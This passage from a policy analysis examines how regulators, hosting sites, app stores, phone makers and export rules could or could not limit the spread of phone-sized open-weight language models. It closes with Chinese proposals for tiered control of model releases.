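A regulator could also require any company that compresses a model to test it. PrismML is a known firm with a product to sell, so it would probably comply, and a test would at least show whether compression had damaged the refusals that ordinary users rely on. An anonymous uploader would ignore the rule. The most dependable approach is to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's on any model small enough to fit on a phone once compressed, before the original developer publishes it.

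### Hosting sites, app stores and phone makers

Once copies exist, the remaining controls can make a model harder to find, install or run, but none of them can reach every copy.

Removing a file from a hosting site such as Hugging Face is worth doing for models built for abuse, because most users look for models on well-known sites. Removal does much less to limit a popular general model, because users can upload it again to a site in another country. Hosting sites would also find it hard to check every model. *Beyond the Binary* put the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000 in July 2025.

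App stores have more control over ordinary users, especially on the iPhone, where most people can install apps only from Apple's store. Apple could require every chat app to filter answers for children and block weights from elsewhere. Google could set the same rules for its Play store, but Android users can also install apps from other sources. On either system, programmers can install apps they build on their own phones, so app-store rules, like guard models, mainly protect people who want protection.

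Phone makers control the hardware, so they could in principle restrict models already on people's phones. A system update could lower the memory available to each app, but this would also affect games and photo editors. An update could instead let the NPU run only approved models, but any model could still run on the main processor, often generating text at a similar speed. The operating system can't easily distinguish a language model's arithmetic from any other program's. Owners could also refuse the update.

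### Export rules and borders

Export rules work best on things that cross a border in one place, such as chips, or that a company can switch off. When the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, the company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar order could not have turned off Gemma 4 on people's phones.

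The United States has never had an export rule for published weights. A rule from January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the government withdrew it two days before companies had to comply. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that Washington currently has no legal tool for controlling weights. A ban on Chinese models would bind American companies but wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

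Controls on chips can slow the training of the largest models, which is Amodei's aim, but they can do little about phone-sized ones. A thousand H100 chips, each running at the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could train the assumed 4-billion-parameter model in a week. Chip controls could still affect phone-sized models indirectly, because developers often use larger models to train small ones.

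A government has the most power over a release before it happens. Many of the strongest open models now come from China, and Tech Policy Press points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. The outlet infers from the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 that officials did not consider their risk unacceptable. Cheung and Wang describe open models as a way for China to offset its shortage of computing power and win users abroad, which gives officials reasons to want such releases.

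That policy may be changing for the largest models. At a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers would register ordinary open models, put frontier models through a security assessment and export controls, and in principle not publish models that bear on national security. The proposal is not law, but the Ministry of Commerce has already discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Under Chen's proposal, phone-sized models would probably need only registration, but the larger models that developers use to train them could become harder to get.
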